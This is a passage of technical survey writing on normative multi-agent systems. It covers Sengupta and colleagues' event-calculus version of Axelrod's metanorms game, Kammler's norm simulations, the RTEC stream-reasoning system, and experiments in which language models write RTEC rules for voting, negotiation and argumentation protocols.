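Axelrod's program contains no norms as such. It contains instructions to compare boldness with S and to punish with a certain probability, and these instructions work only for this game. Sengupta and colleagues replaced them in *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game* with three expectation rules, one for each choice that an agent has to make. In the notation used earlier, with *contains* for a test of whether a formula mentions a given act, they are:

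```
initially(exp_rule(member(A, society),
                   never(happ(defect(A)))))

initially(exp_rule(sawViolation(B, A, R, _) ∧ contains(defect(A), R),
                   happ(punish(B, A))))

initially(exp_rule(sawViolation(B, A, R, _) ∧ contains(punish(A, _), R),
                   happ(metapunish(B, A))))
```

The top rule forbids members of the society to defect. The middle rule requires B to punish A if B saw A defect, and the last rule requires B to punish A if B saw A fail to punish someone. In each case, R is the part of the expectation that remained when A violated it.

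The fluent *sawViolation* represents the fact that B noticed A's violation. A violation event initiates it:

```
initiates(viol(_, _, _, R), sawViolation(B, A, R, T), T)
    ← responsible(R, A) ∧ agent(B) ∧ A ≠ B
      ∧ holdsAt(s(A, S), T) ∧ random(X) ∧ X < S
```

For each possible observer, the program draws a random number X between 0 and 1, and the observer sees the violation if X is less than the violator's S. The fluent holds from the next time point, so punishment is due one step after the violation. The fluent needs to end after that step, or inertia would keep it true and B would have to punish A repeatedly. Sengupta and colleagues don't print the clause that ends it.

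The printed clause differs from Axelrod's game in two ways. Axelrod uses the S of the original defection to decide whether anyone sees a failure to punish, while this clause uses the S of the agent that failed to punish. Agents defect when their own S is low, so failures to punish are also hard to see in Axelrod's game. They are usually easier to see under this clause, which should make punishment of non-punishers more common. The clause also requires only that the observer and the agent that failed to punish be different agents. A defector could therefore see that someone had failed to punish its defection, and would be expected to punish that agent. Axelrod's rules exclude the defector at this stage.

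The rule against defecting combines *never* with a lasting condition, like the rule against theft by club members. Sengupta and colleagues say it triggers once for each agent at the start, but in that case it would detect only an agent's first defection. To cover all four rounds of a generation, it has to keep creating expectations while membership continues.

### How an agent compares two actions

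The simulation runs on CASP, so each agent's roles determine which actions it considers. Every agent has a "temptation role", in which it chooses between cooperating and defecting, and a "possible punisher role", in which it makes choices about punishment. The program handles at most two relevant actions at a time.

To compare them, the agent uses a *what-if* predicate. It takes two lists of events and works out which fluents would hold and which events would occur if each list happened at the current time point. It then returns only the differences: what would follow from the first list but not the second, and the reverse. Since violations are events, they appear in this output. The agent then chooses as follows:

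```
choose(Action1, Action2, ViolProb):
    neither action causes a violation → choose at random
    both actions cause violations     → choose the less costly one,

or at random if the costs are equal
    only one causes a violation       → choose it with probability ViolProb,

otherwise choose the other
```

When an agent decides whether to punish, ViolProb is 1 minus its vengefulness, because the violation is to do nothing. When it decides whether to defect, it defects if its boldness exceeds S, a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with a boldness of 3/7 therefore defects in three out of seven cases on average, and these are the cases in which it is least likely to be seen.

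Alrawagfeh's agents add up the rewards and penalties each plan would bring and choose the plan with the largest total. An agent in Sengupta and colleagues' simulation finds out only whether an action would break a norm, and its traits then determine what it does. It doesn't calculate whether the violation would benefit it. Instead, natural selection removes agents whose traits have served them badly.

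The two methods also look ahead by different distances. Alrawagfeh's agents project a whole plan, step by step. The what-if predicate covers a single time point, which is enough for these three norms because each violation happens as soon as the agent acts or fails to act. But the predicate would give little warning of a deadline. If a buyer has to pay at time 5, 6 or 7, waiting causes no violation until time 7, so a buyer that spent the money before then would discover the problem too late.

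### A defector, a punisher and a bystander

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the norms with three agents. Agent 2 defects, and the other two see it. Agent 1 punishes agent 2, but agent 3 does not, and agent 1 notices this. The table adds the payoffs from Axelrod's game, assuming that agent 2 takes no part in punishing agent 3.

| Time | What happens | Violation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
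| 2 | agent 2 defects | by agent 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | agent 1 punishes agent 2; agent 3 does nothing | by agent 3 | −2 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | agent 1 punishes agent 3 | none | −2 | 0 | −9 |
| Total | | | −5 | −6 | −10 |

At time 3, agent 3 uses the what-if predicate to predict that punishing would produce a fulfilment and that not punishing would produce a violation. Its vengefulness is 3/7, so it chooses not to punish with probability 4/7, and it does so here.

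Agent 3 ends up worse off than the defector. If it had punished agent 2 at time 3, it would have lost 3 in total instead of 10. Without the metanorm, the example would have ended at time 3 with agent 3 in the best position, at −1, and agent 1 at −3. Agents like agent 3 would then leave more copies than agents like agent 1, until few agents were left to deter defection.

Agent 1 would also have done better to stop at time 3, because no norm requires anyone to punish those who spare a non-punisher. The program would record agent 1's failure as a violation of the third rule, but the violation would have no consequences. The regress that Fornara and Colombetti encountered with sanctions stops here because Axelrod gave each agent a single value for vengefulness, so an agent that readily punishes defectors also readily punishes the lenient, whether or not it benefits from doing so.

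### What the agents evolved to do

Sengupta and colleagues simulated 20 agents for 100 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times. At the end of the runs, average boldness was always low, so agents mostly kept the norm against defecting. Average vengefulness varied from high to moderately low, and the low values differed from Axelrod's results.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the software explains this result. The rule engine in CASP can return only one fixed answer, such as "punish", for an agent's whole turn. An agent that has seen three defectors therefore punishes all of them or none, whereas Axelrod's program makes a separate random decision about each. They had not tested whether this allows less vengeful agents to survive.

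There are reasons to doubt that the restriction is the main cause. An agent punishes the same number of defectors on average under either method, so its expected payoff doesn't change. Only the spread of payoffs grows, so survival depends more on luck. The methods also differ only when an agent sees at least two defectors at once, which is rare once boldness is low. If every agent has a boldness of 1/7, between two and three of an agent's 19 neighbours defect per round, each with an average chance of 1/14 of being seen. The agent then sees about one defector every five rounds. The restriction could matter more in early generations, or when agents punish non-punishers. Changing Axelrod's original algorithm so that each agent makes one random decision per turn would directly test whether the restriction lowers vengefulness.

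The difference may also come from the number of runs. Axelrod did only five, and Sengupta and colleagues did 100 on the advice of Galan and Izquierdo. But they kept Axelrod's 100 generations, and Galan and Izquierdo had found that the metanorm's success does not last in longer runs. The low boldness may therefore be temporary.

The experiment also doesn't show that explicit norms make agents behave better. At each of the three choices, one option always breaks a norm and the other never does, so the what-if predicate's answers never change. Apart from details such as the rule engine, the agents should act exactly as in Axelrod's program. The result is useful as a check that the logic can reproduce a known model. Writing the norms separately can be an advantage only when the norms change.

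### Moving the agents to the flood plain

Sengupta and colleagues therefore took agents that had evolved in Axelrod's game and put them in the flood-plain scenario, with the same procedure for choosing actions but different norms:

```
exp_rule(member(A, citizens), never(location(A, plain)))

exp_rule(happ(viol(never(location(A, plain)))) ∧ location(B, plateau),
         happ(punish(B, A)))
```

The scenario has only two rules, that nobody should live on the plain and that plateau-dwellers should punish anyone who does. Sengupta and colleagues call the second rule a metanorm, although it targets violators, not those who fail to punish them.

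They drew six agents at random from the twenty left at the end of one run. All six had a boldness of zero. Each chose the plateau whenever it could move, so none of them violated the norm or had to punish another.

The transfer shows that the designers could replace the norms without rewriting how agents decide. Alrawagfeh's method also allows this, since an agent can calculate a plan's net value under any set of penalty rules. Axelrod's program would have needed new instructions for each choice.

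It shows much less about whether traits learned in one society suit another. An agent with a boldness of zero obeys every norm whenever it can, so the payoffs of the flood-plain game played no part in the six agents' decisions. If the norm had told citizens to avoid the plateau, the same agents would have lived on the plain and lost their houses to floods.

The outcome also depended on which agents were sampled. Only one of the twenty agents had a boldness above zero (4/7), and a random sample of six leaves out any given agent 70% of the time. In the flood plain scenario, boldness is the probability of choosing the violating action, because there is no S to compare it with. If the bold agent had been sampled, it would have chosen the flood plain more than half the time, regardless of the risk of punishment.

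In that case the punishment rule would have applied, and as printed it has a timing fault. It refers to the violation event without the one-step delay that *sawViolation* provides in the other game. Punishment would therefore be due at the moment of the violation, and any plateau-dweller who responded at the next step would already have broken the rule. The rule also applies to plateau-dwellers who did not notice the violation. Neither problem could show up with six obedient agents.

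Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that breeding a new generation is not a realistic way for agents to learn as they move from one scenario to another. They propose instead that an agent compare its success with another agent's and sometimes adopt the other's boldness and vengefulness. Sengupta's doctoral thesis at the University of Otago, *A generic approach to reasoning about collective action problems using expectations*, extends the approach to team reasoning and to norms that emerge from emotions. After submitting it, Sengupta began to investigate how emotions help agents reason about norms.

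### Different reactions to the same norm

Two numbers capture only part of how a person treats norms. Someone may regularly drive too fast but never smoke where it is forbidden, while an agent with a single value for boldness is equally likely to break either rule if the risk of being seen is the same. *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (Kammler, 2025) starts from the observation that people react differently to the same norm and attend only to the parts that matter to them. This thesis from Umeå University in Sweden is about simulations that policymakers could use to try out a policy before introducing it.

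Kammler's agents judge a norm by its consequences for their needs and values. In the main example, the agents are restaurant owners and guests. A rule about restaurants affects an owner's need for financial stability, which a guest has no reason to consider. Each need has a level that rises and falls, and the agent counts as unsatisfied when that level drops below a threshold.

The agents also deliberate more over some decisions than others. In a familiar situation where nothing prevents the usual action, an agent acts from habit. If it can't perform that action, it looks for an alternative. It uses its most complex deliberation only for a change in the norms. By contrast, every agent in Sengupta and colleagues' simulation runs the what-if predicate at every choice, even though the result is always the same.

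An agent in Kammler's model can obey a norm, violate it, or obey it while circumventing its purpose. Alrawagfeh's miners could already violate norms for profit. Circumvention is harder to represent with the what-if predicate, which only separates actions that cause a violation from those that don't. A government that promised not to compensate flood victims, then refunded their repairs a few steps later, would count as compliant. The limit of two actions per choice also rules out circumvention, since an agent that can only stay on the plain or move to the plateau has no third option that satisfies the norm's wording but defeats its aim.

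Kammler examined the restaurants in three scenarios: with no active norm, with a norm that all agents obey, and with a norm that agents can respond to in different ways. This lets researchers compare a policy's effect under full obedience with its effect on a more varied population. As in the expectation event calculus, norms are explicit objects, and Kammler wants policymakers to be able to add or edit them while the simulation is running. The tool for this is still preliminary. Stating a norm precisely is difficult even for specialists, since one misplaced *never* can keep a repealed ban in force, and the tool would have to help people who are not programmers do it.

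## Monitoring norms in event streams and writing the rules with language models, 2010 to 2026

An agent that consults the rules before each act needs a quick answer, but a simple event-calculus program slows down as the narrative grows. This slowdown hardly matters in a short simulation with 20 agents, but is a serious problem in an online market where thousands of traders exchange messages for months.

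A voting procedure from Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis (2022), in *Stream Reasoning with Cycles*, shows where the time goes. A motion passes through four stages. In the notation below, initiatedAt(F = V, T) means that fluent F takes the value V because of an event at time T, and the event itself is one of the conditions:

```
initiatedAt(status(M) = proposed, T)
    ← happensAt(propose(P, M), T) ∧ holdsAt(status(M) = null, T)

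initiatedAt(status(M) = voting, T)
    ← happensAt(second(S, M), T) ∧ holdsAt(status(M) = proposed, T)

initiatedAt(status(M) = voted, T)
    ← happensAt(close_ballot(C, M), T) ∧ holdsAt(status(M) = voting, T)

initiatedAt(status(M) = null, T)
    ← happensAt(declare(C, M, Result), T) ∧ holdsAt(status(M) = voted, T)
```

Suppose a motion starts out as proposed. A member seconds it at time 1, the chair closes the ballot at time 2 and declares the result at time 3, and a member proposes the motion again at time 4. The new proposal counts only if the motion's status is null at time 4. The status depends on whether the declaration at time 3 was valid, which depends on the closing of the ballot at time 2, which depends on the seconding at time 1. The program works back to the start, then works forward again and checks at each stage that nothing else changed the status.

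Mantenoglou and colleagues print this proof in 30 steps, omitting some routine ones. If somebody proposes the same motion again at time 5, the program repeats 27 of those steps, only to find that the status is no longer null.

They calculate that in the worst case the time needed is proportional to

```
ω² × r × k
```

where ω is the number of time points under consideration, r is the number of fluent values that depend on one another, and k is the cost of checking for one change at one time point. Doubling the number of time points therefore quadruples the work. In their experiment, a program that stored no intermediate results needed more than ten seconds for 80 time points, both for voting and for the NetBill market. They describe the measured growth as exponential, although their own formula is only quadratic.

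### Dividing the narrative among several machines

In *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues split the narrative into parts. They assumed that agents could not work out the norms themselves, because an agent may have little memory or battery power and sees only part of its surroundings. A separate service therefore tells the agents which actions they can perform and which are permitted.

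Their test was a grid game in which agents earn points by taking coloured packets to matching destinations. An agent can drop a flag to tell others that an area has no packets left. Since the agents compete, one may drop a flag where packets remain to mislead the rest. The rules forbid dropping a flag in a square next to a packet, and a violator loses points. As printed, the rule doesn't cover a flag on the packet's own square, unless the program counts a square as adjacent to itself.

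When an agent attempts an act, the service checks in parallel whether the act is possible and whether the rules permit it. An impossible act fails, while a forbidden but possible act goes ahead and leads to a sanction.

With 10, 30 or 50 agents on a 40 × 40 grid, the time to answer a query grew linearly with the number of events. For the same number of events, queries were faster with more agents, because the program indexes its records by agent. If the agents produce 5,000 events in equal shares, a query about one agent searches at most 500 entries when there are 10 agents and at most 100 when there are 50.

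Urovi and colleagues then divided the grid between two or four *containers*, each of which keeps the narrative for its own part. One container was fastest up to about 500 events. From 500 to 3,500 events, two and four containers performed about equally well, and both beat one. After that, two were better than four. Few packets remained by then, so agents searched more widely and crossed more often from one container to another. The time for a query with d containers is

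```
T(d) = T(1) / d + i × c
```

where i is the number of interactions between containers and c is the cost of each. Suppose a query takes 80 milliseconds with one container. The first term is then 40 with two containers and 20 with four, so four are better only if they add less than 20 milliseconds of extra interaction. Dividing the narrative also does nothing to stop its growth, and queries still slow down the longer the system runs.

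### Storing conclusions as events arrive

The Cached Event Calculus, which Chittaro and Montanari introduced in 1996, computes the effects of each event when it arrives and stores the periods in which each fluent holds. It then answers queries by looking up these periods. The Reactive Event Calculus, which Chesani and colleagues used from 2009 to track commitments, uses a lighter version of this method.

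Late reports, such as the secretary's report of Omar's appointment, take a lot of computation to handle, because the Cached Event Calculus has to follow each correction from fluent to fluent. In *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus*, Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras (2015) judged the amount of computation to be very high when many fluents depend on one another. They found it simpler and faster to discard all recent conclusions at regular intervals and compute them again.

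### Fluents as lists of intervals

Their program is the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a logic-programming version of the event calculus built for fast reasoning over streams of events. Fluents have values, as in Artikis and Sergot's NetBill rules, and a new value ends the old one. For each value, RTEC computes a list of *maximal intervals*, the longest unbroken periods in which the fluent has that value. To check whether the fluent has that value at a given time, RTEC looks for an interval that contains the time.

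RTEC builds the list by pairing each start point with the first end point after it and ignoring any start points in between. Suppose a consumer joins NetBill at time 2 and leaves at time 50. The market suspends consumers for ten time points when they miss a payment, and this consumer misses payments at times 8, 11 and 30.

| Fluent | Start points | End points | Maximal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
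| in_market = true | 2 | 50 | 3–50 |
| suspended = true | 8, 11, 30 | 18, 21, 40 | 9–18, 31–40 |

The start at 8 pairs with the end at 18. RTEC ignores the start at 11, because the suspension is already under way, and the end at 21, because no suspension is under way then. These intervals follow the 2022 version, in which a value holds from the step after its start point through its end point. The 2015 version includes the start point and excludes the end point, so the first suspension would run from 8 to 17.

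RTEC has three operations for combining lists of intervals. *Union* gives the times in at least one list, *intersection* the times in all of them, and *relative complement* the times in one list but none of the others. If consumers may accept quotes whenever they are in the market and not suspended, the relative complement gives the permitted times here as 3–8, 19–30 and 41–50.

That answer lets the consumer back in too early, because a single fluent can't represent two overlapping suspensions. The payment missed at time 11 should have kept the consumer out until time 21. If the designer gives each missed payment its own fluent, the suspensions are 9–18, 12–21 and 31–40. Their union is 9–21 and 31–40, so the consumer may accept quotes at 3–8, 22–30 and 41–50. If a certain merchant is in the market only from 5 to 25, the two can make a contract at 5–8 and 22–25, where the merchant's interval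 intersects the consumer's.

Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis (2025), in *Reasoning over Streams of Events with Delayed Effects*, extended RTEC to events whose effects come later, which offers another way to correct the suspension. In the notation of Mantenoglou (2026), in *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition*, the designer would write:

```
fi(suspended = true, suspended = false, 10)
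p(suspended = true)
```

The first line ends a suspension ten time points after it begins. The second restarts the count if another offence occurs during the suspension, so the offence at time 11 moves the end from 18 to 21.

The interval operations also reduce the number of rules needed. Without them, a fluent that holds whenever n other fluents all hold needs 2ⁿ − 1 rules for its start, one for each group of fluents that might begin together while the rest already hold. That is 3 rules for two fluents and 1,023 for ten. With intersection, one rule with n + 1 conditions is enough.

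Mantenoglou and Artikis (2025), in *Temporal Specification Optimisation for the Event Calculus*, wrote a compiler that finds and replaces such groups of rules. It reduced 131 rules for recognising human activities to 17, and the number of conditions in a set of rules about legal contracts from 469 to 182. Reasoning became roughly 10 to 100 times faster on data about human activities, ships and public transport. They had no data for the contracts, so a speedup for rules about obligations and powers is expected but not yet measured.

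### Forgetting old events

RTEC runs at regular query times and considers only the events in a *window* of recent time points. It discards older events, so its computing time depends on the length of the window instead of the whole narrative. If a fluent began before the window and has not ended, RTEC keeps its start point, so someone who joined years ago still counts as a member.

Late reports are lost if the window is too short. In the committee example, the secretary reported at time 10 that Omar had become chair at time 5. With a window of six time points, the run at time 10 covers times 5 to 10, so it includes the appointment and shows that Ruth had no permission to open the meeting at time 7. With a window of five, the run covers only times 6 to 10, so it discards the appointment, keeps Ruth as chair and records no breach.

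A designer who wants to monitor norms therefore has to know how late reports can be. Mantenoglou and colleagues give the example of ships' position signals, which can arrive more than six hours late when satellites relay them. The institution would need a separate archive for any duty that someone may dispute months later.

### Rules that depend on one another

Within a window, RTEC first computes the fluents that depend only on events, then the fluents that depend on those, and so on, storing each result for the next level. This order does not work if the rules form a cycle. In NetBill, a suspended agent cannot make a contract, and breaking another contract can get it suspended. The four stages of a motion also form a cycle.

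The 2015 version could not handle such rules, although their circularity is harmless because each value depends on what happened earlier. The 2022 extension treats the fluents in a cycle as one level and stores the result for each time point as soon as it is computed. When the second proposal arrives at time 5, the program finds the nearest earlier stored result, which is that the status was null at time 4. It then checks whether anything changed the status from time 4 onward and finds the first proposal, without going back to the seconding at time 1. The worst-case amount of computation falls to ω × k, so it only doubles when the window doubles.

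RTEC can be much faster than other event-calculus systems. In *Composite Event Recognition with Arbitrary Specifications*, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2025) gave 3,200 events to a newer version of RTEC and to two other systems. RTEC needed about 10 milliseconds, while an implementation of the Reactive Event Calculus needed about three minutes, or 18,000 times as long. They stopped the third system, Fusemate, after 30 minutes.

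The developers of RTEC ran this comparison themselves, on rules with the kind of cycles their program was designed for. The events came from simulated people who met and moved around, and the rules contained no norms. However, the 2022 paper had included a comparison on the four voting rules. As the number of events in a window rose from 800 to 6,400, RTEC's time hardly changed, while the Reactive Event Calculus's time rose considerably.

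### Having a language model write the rules

Kammler wanted policymakers to be able to add norms to a simulation. Those who cannot write the rules themselves could describe the norms in ordinary English and have a large language model write the rules. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2025) used such models to write RTEC definitions of activities. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) describes and tests *genRTEC*, which extends the method to multi-agent systems.

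The language model writes the rules once, and RTEC then applies them to every message. Asking the model to judge each message would be too slow and expensive in a busy market, according to Kouvaras and colleagues. The method consists of a fixed sequence of prompts:

| Prompt | Content | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| R | the predicates of RTEC and their meanings | once |
| S | the two forms of rule (start and end points, or intervals), with examples | once |
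| E | the events that can happen, such as casting a vote | for each protocol |
| B | background facts, if there are any | for each protocol |
| G | a description of one part of the protocol, such as the status of a motion | for each part |

The examples in prompt S came from ship monitoring. The model received neither corrections nor sample rules for the protocol it had to write.

Kouvaras and colleagues got better results when, in their descriptions, they numbered the alternatives in a definition and told the model to reuse fluents it had already defined. When the rules formed a cycle, they also had to warn the model that some terms would be defined later, because models otherwise tended to write inconsistent rules.

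They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on three protocols. The negotiation protocol is a version of NetBill, and the voting protocol has the four stages described above. In the argumentation protocol, a proponent claims a thesis and an opponent questions it. The two take turns claiming, conceding, retracting or denying propositions, and when time runs out a third agent, the determiner, declares the winner. The rules also cover matters such as institutional power, permission, obligation and sanctions.

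| Protocol | Hand-written rules | Conditions in those rules | Items in the test data | Model with a perfect accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 15 | 27 | 132,000 | Claude |
| Voting | 15 | 29 | 100,000 | Claude |
| Argumentation | 24 | 61 | 100,000 | GPT-5 |

Each model wrote each set of rules five times. Kouvaras and colleagues used three measures to compare the results with the hand-written rules:

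- *Accuracy* is an F1 score, which combines the share of the generated output that is correct with the share of the correct output that the generated rules produce. Suppose the hand-written rules put an agent under a duty at ten time points, and the generated rules do so at only five of those and at no others. The two shares are 100% and 50%, which gives a score of 0.67.
- *Similarity* pairs each generated rule with its closest hand-written counterpart and compares them condition by condition. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much correction a person would have to do.
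- *Reasoning time* is the average time RTEC takes to process a window with the generated rules.

For each protocol, at least one model wrote rules that produced the same output as the hand-written rules, and with few exceptions these rules ran about as fast. But no model was fully accurate on all three protocols. Claude made errors in argumentation, and GPT-5 and Gemini made errors in negotiation. Someone without hand-written rules for comparison would not have known which model to trust.

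Newer models have superseded all three, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a designer would get now. It is also unclear which Claude model was used, since the paper names Sonnet 4 but cites the announcement of Sonnet 4.5.

### An "or" that became an "and"

In the argumentation protocol, conceding a proposition normally means that the speaker accepts it. The description given to the models states that this happens if the concession is not objectionable or if nobody objects to it. The hand-written version has a separate rule for each alternative. Claude sometimes wrote a single rule that contained both conditions:

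```
initiatedAt(premise(A, Q) = explicit, T)
    ← happensAt(concede(A, Q), T)
      ∧ holdsAt(premise(A, Q) = unconfirmed, T)
      ∧ not holdsAt(objectionable(A, concede, Q) = true, T)
      ∧ not happensAt(objected, T)
```

The effect of this change is clear from the four possible cases:

| Is the concession objectionable? | Does anyone object? | Hand-written rules | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
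| no | no | takes effect | takes effect |
| no | yes | takes effect | no effect |
| yes | no | takes effect | no effect |
| yes | yes | no effect | no effect |

Under Claude's rule, a groundless objection is enough to cancel a proper concession. This could change the result of the debate, because if both sides have accepted the thesis by the end, the determiner may declare only the proponent the winner. Numbering the two alternatives in the description did not prevent the error. The faulty rules also ran faster than the correct ones, because fewer concessions took effect and RTEC had fewer intervals to compute.

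### Votes that stay in force after the ballot

The voting protocol records each agent's vote as a fluent with the value *aye*, *nay* or *null*. When the status of a motion returns to null, so should the votes:

```
initiatedAt(voted(V, M) = null, T)
    ← happensAt(start(status(M) = null), T)
```

Here *start* is a built-in event that marks the beginning of an interval. Gemini left this rule out. Suppose three members vote on a motion, it loses, and somebody later proposes it again. The last two columns give the votes on record at each time, before the event at that time takes effect.

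| Time | Event | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ruth votes aye; Omar and Lena vote nay | none | none |
| 4 | the chair closes the ballot | 1 aye, 2 nays | 1 aye, 2 nays |
| 5 | the chair declares that the motion has lost | 1 aye, 2 nays | 1 aye, 2 nays |
| 7 | a member proposes the motion again | none | 1 aye, 2 nays |
| 8 | another member seconds it | none | 1 aye, 2 nays |
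| 10 | Ruth votes aye; the others are absent | none | 1 aye, 2 nays |
| 12 | the chair closes the ballot | 1 aye | 1 aye, 2 nays |

If a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, the motion should pass by one vote to none. Without the rule, the two old nays persist by inertia and the motion loses again. The missing rule for the old chair caused the same kind of fault in the committee example, and in both cases the program runs without an error message.

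Some differences from the hand-written rules were harmless. GPT-5 sometimes added four rules to end each stage of a motion, although RTEC already ends the old value when a new one begins.

Another difference may be an improvement. In negotiation, GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes included the merchant's name in the consumer's obligation to send a payment order, while the hand-written rule names only the consumer, the payment server and the goods. The accuracy score fell because the fluents' names did not match, although the periods of obligation were the same in the test. The extra name also slowed reasoning, because RTEC had to consider every pair of consumer and merchant. But if a consumer bought the same goods from two merchants, the hand-written fluent would merge the two debts, and paying one could cancel both.

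### Whether the description captured the norm

The accuracy score depends on the test data as well as the rules. If nobody in the 100,000 argumentation messages had raised a groundless objection or let an improper concession go unchallenged, the rule with Claude's "and" would have scored perfectly. Data generators produced the messages for all three protocols, so rare disputes occur only if the generators' designers thought to include them.

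The score also depends on the hand-written rules being correct. Kouvaras and colleagues wrote the argumentation rules themselves, and their descriptions are close to the code. The voting description, for example, states that votes become null when the motion's status becomes null, a detail that a committee secretary would be unlikely to mention. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can translate a precise description, not whether the description captures the norm that the institution intended.

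The rule for seconding a motion shows how the two can differ. The paper's summary of the protocol requires *another* member to second the motion, but the description given to the models mentions only "an agent". The printed hand-written rule, like the one at the start of this section, does not require S and P to be different agents. A model that reproduced this rule would receive full marks, even though a member could propose a motion, second it and start a vote alone.

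The printed rules for closing a ballot and declaring the result contain another slip. They represent being chair as an event that happens at the time, although it is a role that an agent holds. Taken literally, the rules mean that nobody could ever close a ballot. This may be only a misprint, but a program comparing other rules with these could not detect that.

Kouvaras and colleagues plan to have RTEC's compiler check the generated rules and send its findings back to the model. The compiler could detect that no rule ever sets a vote to null. The concession rule would be harder to check, because the correct and incorrect versions connect the same fluents. The compiler could not detect that the proposer should not also be the seconder, because nothing in the description forbids this. A committee member could find that mistake without reading any code by trying to second their own motion in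 a trial run.
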